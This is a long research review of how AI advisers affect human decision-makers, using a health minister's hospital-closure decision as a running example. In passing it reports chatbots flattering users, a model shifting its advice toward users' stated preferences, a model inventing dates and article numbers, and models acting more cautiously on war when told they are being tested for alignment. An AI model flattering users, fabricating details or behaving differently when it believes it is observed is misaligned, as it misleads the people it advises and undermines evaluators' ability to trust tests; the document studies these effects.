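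This fits poorly with the theory that people discount the flattery they expect. The warnings gave users a reason to expect more flattery, and they did trust the chatbot less, but they still seem to have believed much of what it implied about them. Perhaps they thought the warning applied to other users. They may also have known that the chatbot was biased without knowing what an unbiased one would have said. A minister who can work out that an estimate of 50 nurses really means 40 can correct for flattery, but users can't learn from a general warning how large the error is or which arguments the adviser left out.

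Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend changing the chatbots themselves, for example by having them present several perspectives or ask questions before they validate the user's view. They did not test either remedy. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give some support to presenting several perspectives, since people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Their results give less support to asking questions, because the number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference.

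## Does AI advice improve decision-makers or make them dependent?

People usually do better with AI advice than without it, but often worse than the AI would have done alone. They follow its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. Several experiments suggest that people who let an AI do the work perform worse when they no longer have it, but these experiments mostly tested skills such as solving fraction problems. No study seems to have tested whether an AI adviser weakens the kind of judgement a minister needs to make a decision about a hospital.

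### Three questions that need different experiments

An adviser could improve every decision a minister makes this year and still leave the minister less able to decide next year. Researchers therefore need different comparisons for different questions:

| Question | Comparison that answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are decisions better with the adviser? | People with the adviser and people without it, and ideally the AI alone | Whether people followed the right parts of the advice |
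| Do people follow it when they should? | People's responses to right advice and to wrong advice | How often the advice is wrong in real life |
| What is left when it is gone? | People who have just lost the adviser and people who never had it | Whether they will ever have to do without it |

Most experiments make only one of these comparisons. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot slightly improved people's answers to questions with a correct answer, but nobody tested how well the same people could answer without it a week later.

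### How far do people move towards advice?

Researchers who study advice often ask for numbers, because a number shows how far someone has moved. A participant makes an estimate, hears the adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the health minister first guesses that 40 of the rural hospital's 100 nurses would move to the larger hospital. The model's estimate is 60, and the minister settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the minister moved three quarters of the way toward the model's estimate. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

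Whether 0.75 helped depends on how many nurses actually move:

| Nurses who move | Minister's error before the advice | Minister's error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 22 | 7 |
| 38 | 2 | 17 |

The minister did the same thing in both cases, so the weight can't show whether someone is gullible or thinks independently.

The minister can still work out a reasonable weight for the model's estimate in advance. If the minister's errors are unrelated to the model's, and neither's estimates are regularly too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is h² / (h² + a²), where h is the typical size of the human's errors and a is that of the adviser's. If the minister is typically wrong by 20 nurses and the model by 10, the best weight is 400 / 500 = 0.8. Even a model that is typically wrong by 30 should get a weight of 400 / 1,300, or about 0.31, because unrelated errors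 partly cancel out.

Flattery makes the weight of advice harder to interpret. Suppose the model flatters the minister by lowering its estimate from 60 to 50, closer to the minister's own 40. If the minister again moves three quarters of the way toward the advice, the final estimate is 47.5 instead of 55, but the weight is still 0.75. If the model just repeats the minister's 40, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, though the minister may become much more confident in the figure.

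The formula doesn't work for a choice such as whether to close the hospital. For choices, researchers count how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. They call doing both "appropriate reliance".

### Are decisions better with AI?

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people.

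Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two. The shortfall against the better of the two therefore seems to persist with generative AI.

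Outperforming the better of the two is a demanding test. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance partly decides which one comes out ahead in an experiment, so the combination has to beat a score that luck has probably raised. The pooled figures also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and results varied widely between studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. These problems don't make the gain over unassisted people implausible, but they are reasons for some caution about the exact figures.

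Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at when the combination works better. AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the model could compile the surgical record and travel times while a minister weighs the interests, although the finding is only a correlation across studies.

### Forecasts and small businesses

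Forecasting resembles a minister's work more than most laboratory tasks do because forecasters face real uncertainty, and researchers can later check the answers. In an early experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some used an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Others used one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

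The two stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One unusual question distorted the results, and without it the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the careless one. Surprisingly, the careless assistant helped a lot even though it was designed to be bad, perhaps because even a careless forecast from a strong model was better than many people's own guesses. The models are now out of date. The control group also had an AI, so the results don't show how people would have done without one.

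A small later study, Ming's *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), suggests that averages like these can hide large differences between users. It used questions from the betting market Polymarket that were settled between November 2025 and January 2026. The 77 participants worked in teams of three, with or without an AI, but each made their own forecasts. Ming scored them by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaging over questions and multiplying by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 25.

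| Forecasters | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

Together, the three groups with AI average about 13.6, hardly better than people alone. But the people who reasoned back and forth with it did slightly better than the average model, while those who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Ming's description suggests that the second group used the model to reinforce their own reasoning rather than to challenge it.

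The successful group scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. Two of these traits are part of wise reasoning, so the user's wisdom may matter as much as the adviser's. But the study is a pilot, and a larger one is needed to show whether the pattern is real. Ming sorted people into groups afterwards by how they had worked, two of the groups had only nine members, and teammates had discussed the questions with one another.

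A much stronger trial with an older model produced similar evidence. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* tested GPT-4 as an adviser to small businesses in Kenya. The researchers recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls and car washes, and gave a random half of them an AI adviser on WhatsApp, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and four in five owners had never used generative AI.

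On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose to carry out.

This is a problem for advice on open-ended questions. A model might suggest that the health minister share surgeons between the two hospitals, keep a midwife in the town, or buy another ambulance. Each would be sensible in some districts, but a minister who doesn't know this district well enough to tell which option fits may pick the one that sounds best.

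### Do people follow AI when it is wrong?

To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong. In *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. About two thirds could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one at random.

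Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people who had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

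Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little thought of their own, and the results support that description. But averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. People can therefore do better overall with an adviser even when they are poor judges of when to follow it.

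Access to AI advice can also make people less likely to decline a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about minor details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a weak model and questions that it nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined only 3%.

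In another of these experiments, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and get more questions right. But even when reminded of the money before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

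This matters for intellectual humility, because a minister who would have said "we don't know how many nurses would move" might instead quote the model's figure. But the advice in these experiments was almost always wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. Marcoccia and colleagues found that leading models often got most of the same questions right, and it would have been sensible for people advised by one of those models to answer more often.

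People don't accept all AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People may also follow advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a matter such as their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice didn't improve people's well-being, though some good decisions don't make people happier within two weeks.

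Advice from a chatbot can also compete with advice from people. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field trial in which some patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and 17% of those with access did so. Patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice than those without it. A minister with access to a chatbot could likewise become less inclined to follow the ministry's own experts. Whether that would be harmful again depends on whether the chatbot or the experts are right.

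### Liking an adviser without following it

People can prefer an adviser and still do what they would have done anyway. In an experiment from November 2026, Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

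Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The amount people named before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it. ChatGPT may still have reduced donations somewhat, as the true difference from no advice could plausibly be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of £1.

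Maier and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of adviser had the same effect because they gave much the same advice. When ChatGPT suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it seems to have moved a long way towards the views of the people it was advising. Testing advisers with written dilemmas could therefore mislead, since a model's answer to a tester may differ greatly from its advice to a person who has already expressed a preference.

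People's tastes in advisers are not simply for agreement, though. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, first measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. They then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers, and asked which adviser the person would want to consult about a similar decision:

| What the adviser shared with the participant | Share of choices |
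|---|---|
| The reasons but not the decision | 40% |
| Both the reasons and the decision | 31% |
| The decision but not the reasons | 29% |

Suppose the health minister cares most about patients' safety and therefore leans towards closing the hospital. The adviser in the first row would argue for keeping it open because a 50-minute drive is dangerous in an emergency. This is close to what good counsel should do, since it uses the minister's own concern for safety to challenge the decision. The result also gives some hope that unwelcome advice can compete with flattery, which people in other experiments preferred to criticism.

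But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, and nobody had to act on the advice. They also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Some participants who picked the adviser in the first row may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

Participants no longer preferred that adviser when they chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. They also turned down all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices about whom to consult to 27% of choices about who should draft a message and 38% of choices about who should act for them.

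### What happens when the AI is taken away?

The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that withdraw the AI and compare its users with people who never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant that could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

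This comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying. The second experiment fixed this by testing everybody beforehand. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank, to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear. The effect appears real but modest. The third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

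How people had used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal:

| Second experiment | Problems solved alone afterwards | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI mainly to get answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 77% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes. Nobody earned more for solving more problems, so some of the people who skipped problems may have had no reason to try them. It is also unclear whether the AI users lost a skill or just missed the practice the others got.

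Longer studies of learning have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it, although a version designed to tutor them did less harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them, while calculators saved time without the same loss. The paper's explanation is that a calculator does one step while the student controls the reasoning, whereas a chatbot can do the reasoning too.

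People may not notice how AI help changes their own skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Those who had asked for help also overestimated how well they had done. But weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so this comparison can't establish how much of the difference the AI caused.

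The best-known evidence from working professionals is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

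A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients if it reflected lost skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects serious objections to that interpretation. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. If the doctors had become worse at the job, one would also expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither clearly did.

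Some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection software did better in their later independent examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But software that points out what a beginner has missed might plausibly teach the beginner to see it.

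### Has anyone measured a loss of judgement?

These studies mostly measure technical skills, such as solving fraction problems or noticing a growth. Deciding whether to close a hospital involves judging what information is missing, whose interests count and when to change one's mind. No study seems to have tested how well people reason about such questions after using an AI adviser and then losing access to it.

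The closest study is probably *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people discussed news items with an AI. The conversations helped them judge the items at the time, but they became worse at recognising fake news on their own, while their ability to recognise real news stayed about the same. They came to rely on the AI's verdicts without learning how to check a story. This is a loss of judgement in the ordinary sense, but news stories are either true or false, and much of what a minister has to decide is not.

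The experiments on saying "I don't know" also concern judgement, but the AI was available throughout, so they don't show whether people would go back to admitting ignorance without it. The fraction problems that people skipped in the experiments by Liu and colleagues may indicate less willingness to keep working on a hard problem, which also matters in a decision-maker. But this is far from showing that AI advice could leave a minister unable to make a decision without a chatbot.

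Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a group of trainee officials an AI adviser for six months, then asking the whole group to analyse several new dilemmas without it. Raters who didn't know who had used the adviser could record which serious problems each person noticed, how well their confidence matched the evidence and whether they reached a decision. The first few months of use might improve people's judgement if the adviser kept raising questions that they learned to ask themselves.

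### When is it reasonable to rely on a better adviser?

Relying heavily on an adviser is often sensible. Few people would criticise a minister for accepting an engineer's view on whether a bridge is safe. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrendering to a statistically better system may be the best choice in some fields, and Marcoccia and colleagues describe following AI advice as usually rational.

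A little arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Take a series of yes-or-no questions on which the adviser is right a share p of the time. Somebody who always follows it will be right equally often. Somebody who sometimes overrules it gains by rejecting wrong advice and loses by rejecting right advice, so overruling pays only if:

(1 − p) × share of wrong advice rejected > p × share of right advice rejected

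In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong advice they saw and 7.3% of the right advice. Rejecting advice at these rates would be better than always following it only if the adviser were right less than about 73% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, someone who did this would correct about two mistakes in every 100 questions and make between six and seven new ones. This may be why people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

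The argument for relying on an AI adviser is strongest when the question has an answer, the adviser has a good record on that kind of question, and it will still be available next time. Even then, the user may know something the adviser doesn't. If the chief nurse has just told the minister that half the staff are about to retire, the minister should overrule the model's estimate.

The formula has no value for p when applied to the closure decision as a whole, because there is no established correct answer to check against. A minister can reasonably accept the model's estimate of surgical complications, but the accuracy of that estimate doesn't give the model a better claim to decide how many complications would justify a longer drive.

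People can lose a skill such as long division to a reliable tool without much harm. Losing judgement is riskier because decision-makers need it to decide whether to keep following an AI adviser. A minister who has stopped forming views about hospitals may not notice when a new version of the model starts giving worse advice.

### Designs that keep people thinking

One simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske tested this on 130 people with two well-known puzzles (*Thinking Twice*, 2026). Those without AI got 33.0% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right. A third group first had the chance to answer alone, then saw the same puzzle with ChatGPT available. They got 38.5% right alone and 66.7% the second time.

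That is a large benefit from a small change, but it may not come from deeper thinking. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and people who had answered first consulted it about twice as often, perhaps because trying the puzzle showed them it was hard and they needed help. If the answers had been wrong, consulting it more often might have made them do worse. The method needs testing with advice that is sometimes wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

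Writing down an answer before consulting the AI could also backfire if people become attached to it. The forecasters in Ming's pilot who used AI to check a guess did worst. So a minister who writes down a view on the hospital before opening the chat should probably ask the model what is wrong with that view rather than whether it is right.

Another approach is for the AI to withhold answers. Ming had 30 other people make forecasts with a model that only asked questions and prompted them to reason. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with the AI, compared with 21% in the main study. But people who would otherwise have copied its answers had nothing to copy, and their average score worsened from 10.4 to 14.9, about the same as for people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at around 1 or 2 out of 10. A minister with a choice of chatbots would presumably stop using one like this.

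Hints may be a better compromise. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who used AI for hints did about as well afterwards as those who never had AI, and the tutoring version in the school trial did less harm than ordinary GPT-4. Hints suit a student, who has time and wants to learn, but an official with a briefing due in an hour may need the answer.

Rewards and feedback have the clearest effect on appropriate reliance. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and followed slightly more of the right advice. By the formula above, being this selective would help if the adviser were right no more than about 84% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from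 that of the feedback.

A minister who closes a hospital doesn't get feedback within seconds. But officials could practise on smaller questions that resolve quickly, such as how many nurses will apply for a post or how long an ambulance will take on a winter evening. They would write down their own estimate, the model's and their final one, then compare all three with what happened. After a few dozen rounds, they would have some idea of how much weight to give the model's estimates, at least on questions of that kind.

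## Do these findings hold for policymakers?

Nobody knows yet whether these findings hold for policymakers, because hardly any of the evidence comes from people who govern. No published trial seems to have given elected leaders or senior officials AI advice on an open-ended policy question and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who had none. Experiments with benefits advisers, military cadets and security professionals suggest that training may protect people somewhat against wrong advice. Studies of what models recommend on policy questions suggest that their advice can change for reasons that should make no difference.

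### Experiments with officials and people like them

Governments have run large trials of AI, mostly to find out whether it saves time. Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* describes one in which 20,000 British civil servants used tools such as Microsoft Copilot for three months. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found the tool useful for basic administration but of limited value for complex work. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* describes a review which found that most such studies measure time or money saved, not whether services improved.

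A trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles comes closer to testing advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations who help people apply for food stamps. They gave the caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefit's complicated rules. 31 caseworkers worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were right.

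| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones, the two mistakes that appropriate reliance is meant to avoid. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65%, though copying it would have given them 100%. Their experience, four years on average, did not make them good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

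Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less likely than the public to follow an AI's wrong advice on easier tasks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. When the AI was wrong on the easier tasks, about 8% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18% of the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public responded to tested and untested advisers in almost the same way.

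Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference. Timing may also explain it, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI.

They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because anyone who kept their first answer counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers say they looked only at advice that contradicted the first answer. But the 236 cadets each did five easier tasks, and four ninths of those tasks came with AI advice, so we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include many cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change.

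Other military studies have found more caution than blind trust. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which people tended to distrust an algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike might do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust. The VCU Wilder School reports on two crisis simulations that Christopher Whyte, a political scientist who teaches there, ran with military and policy professionals. Participants who had AI as a tactical aid behaved much as people do in a crisis without it. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence.

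None of these tasks is much like deciding whether to close a hospital. The caseworkers' questions and the aircraft task had right answers, and the cadets had no manifesto to defend, as elected policymakers may.

Elected politicians have taken part in at least one large experiment with a language model, though not as people seeking advice. In 2020 researchers emailed over 7,000 US state legislators letters written by people or by GPT-3, an early model. Response rates differed by only 2%, as Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports. Trials of advice would be harder to arrange, but two related projects are on a public register:

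- Bazzoli (2025), in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, planned to have at least 1,000 Italian policymakers choose between summaries of evidence by experts, by AI, or by AI under expert supervision, at different prices and speeds. The register lists no results.
- *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* will give people who make economic policy in Sri Lanka access to an AI platform for finding research. It runs until January 2028.

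The first would show which summaries policymakers want, and the second mainly measures attitudes and reported habits. Neither is designed to test whether anyone makes better decisions.

### Models given policy tasks

Studies of the models themselves are easier to run. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked each to write the likely official justification, five times per proposal. An LLM judge then scored each of the 450 results from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the real justification. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

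The models did best on proposals that follow a standard pattern, such as those carrying out European Union directives. They did worst where the reasons were local and political, as with a proposal to earmark money for a particular religious institution. In those cases, they tended to invent plausible reasons. Claude Haiku was good at finding the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with wrong dates or made-up article numbers, which a busy legislator could easily miss.

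The scores are not very informative, because the judge never gave less than 3 and longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56). More importantly, an official justification argues for a proposal that somebody has already decided to put forward. A model that matched the health ministry's justification perfectly would have repeated the arguments for closure and left out whatever the ministry left out, which is useful in a speechwriter but close to the opposite of giving advice.

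Summarising documents looks more neutral, but involves choices too. Two Cambridge researchers, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI, as Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading closely | Found implied relationships and unstated assumptions |
| Statistical program that groups words | 14 rough topics, without quotations |
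| Analysts working with a custom version of GPT-4 | 713 labelled points with quotations, which the analysts grouped into 12 themes |
| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labelled points and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine |

The models missed context that the experts noticed, but the most useful result for anyone who relies on summaries is the reduction from 57 themes to nine. The researchers had to write rules for merging themes, and those rules determined which ones remained. Someone who summarised the town's objections to the hospital closure this way might merge "the road floods in winter" into "transport", and the minister would not see the original objection.

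Naming the reader can also change the advice. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts like those German officials might write. In one, it asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and named the politician the answer was for. Replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer. This didn't happen every time, and AlgorithmWatch didn't measure how common it is. Still, officials have good reason to tell a model whom they are briefing, and some government guidance encourages it.

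### Advice on war

Researchers have tested models on war more than on most other policy. In Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. Launching wins at once. In one version Alpha is losing, in another the two are level, and in the third Alpha will win anyway. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Some of the launch rates differed enormously:

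| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning anyway | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning anyway | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning anyway | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in English about the version in which Alpha is winning anyway, it launched 93% of the time. When told to reason in Japanese about the same English question, it launched 37% of the time. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up the people a strike would kill, though the question hadn't mentioned them.

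The high launch rates are weak evidence of what these models would advise in a real crisis, because the exercise looks like a board game and the model is told that its leaders expect to win. The differences between languages are more worrying, because two allied governments could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get opposite advice without knowing it. Claude translated the questions, so small differences in wording may have contributed to these differences, but they can't explain the effect of changing only the language of the reasoning.

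*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a newer experiment on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked each model to imagine leading a country and to rate its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

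That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support. They did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths.

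No head of government will begin a question with that sentence. If it lets a model recognize a test of its wisdom, the model may seem more careful about war than it would be when advising a government. Testers should make their dilemmas look like ordinary requests, with the attachments, abbreviations and impatient tone of real ones.

The broadest benchmark of foreign policy advice is already out of date. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 400 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two others recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude. All eight recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia, according to *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, published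 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The benchmark measures models' leanings rather than the quality of their advice, since escalation is sometimes right. But it does show that a government's choice of model can affect whether it hears a case for force.

### How good are human advisers?

These failings matter less if human advisers are no better. The best-known evidence on this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts on average did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

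Tetlock called the more accurate experts foxes, because they drew on many ideas and readily admitted mistakes, and the less accurate ones hedgehogs, because they explained everything with one big idea. The foxes' habits look a lot like wise reasoning, though his study did not test wisdom. It is some of the better evidence that such habits go with good political judgement. In his later forecasting tournaments, some volunteers were accurate year after year, and a short training course and working in teams both improved their accuracy.

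Human advisers have other weaknesses. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how a first estimate can distort everything that follows, especially when planners work from a single scenario. Lowy Institute's *When confidence becomes policy* points out that advisers' concern for their reputations can affect what they present as urgent and what they leave out. People also sometimes ignore a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

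Few of the studies of models allow a fair comparison with people. The Touchent study had no human participants. In the Cambridge study, the experts set the standard for depth, so no model could have outscored them on it, and in the Romanian study, the officials' text served as the answer key. Touchent cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that put national security experts and language models through the same simulated US–China crisis. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the models tested were much older.

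A fairer test would give officials the same hospital brief and the same two hours, with advice from their usual staff, from a model, or from both. Reviewers would mark the analyses without knowing which advice each official had received. The officials would also forecast outcomes that can be checked within a year, such as how many nurses move and how many ambulance posts stay empty. Tetlock's results are a reason to add a simple baseline, such as the average outcome of earlier closures. If neither the staff nor the model can beat that average, the minister should use it for the forecasts and keep the advisers for other work.

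### What is different about government

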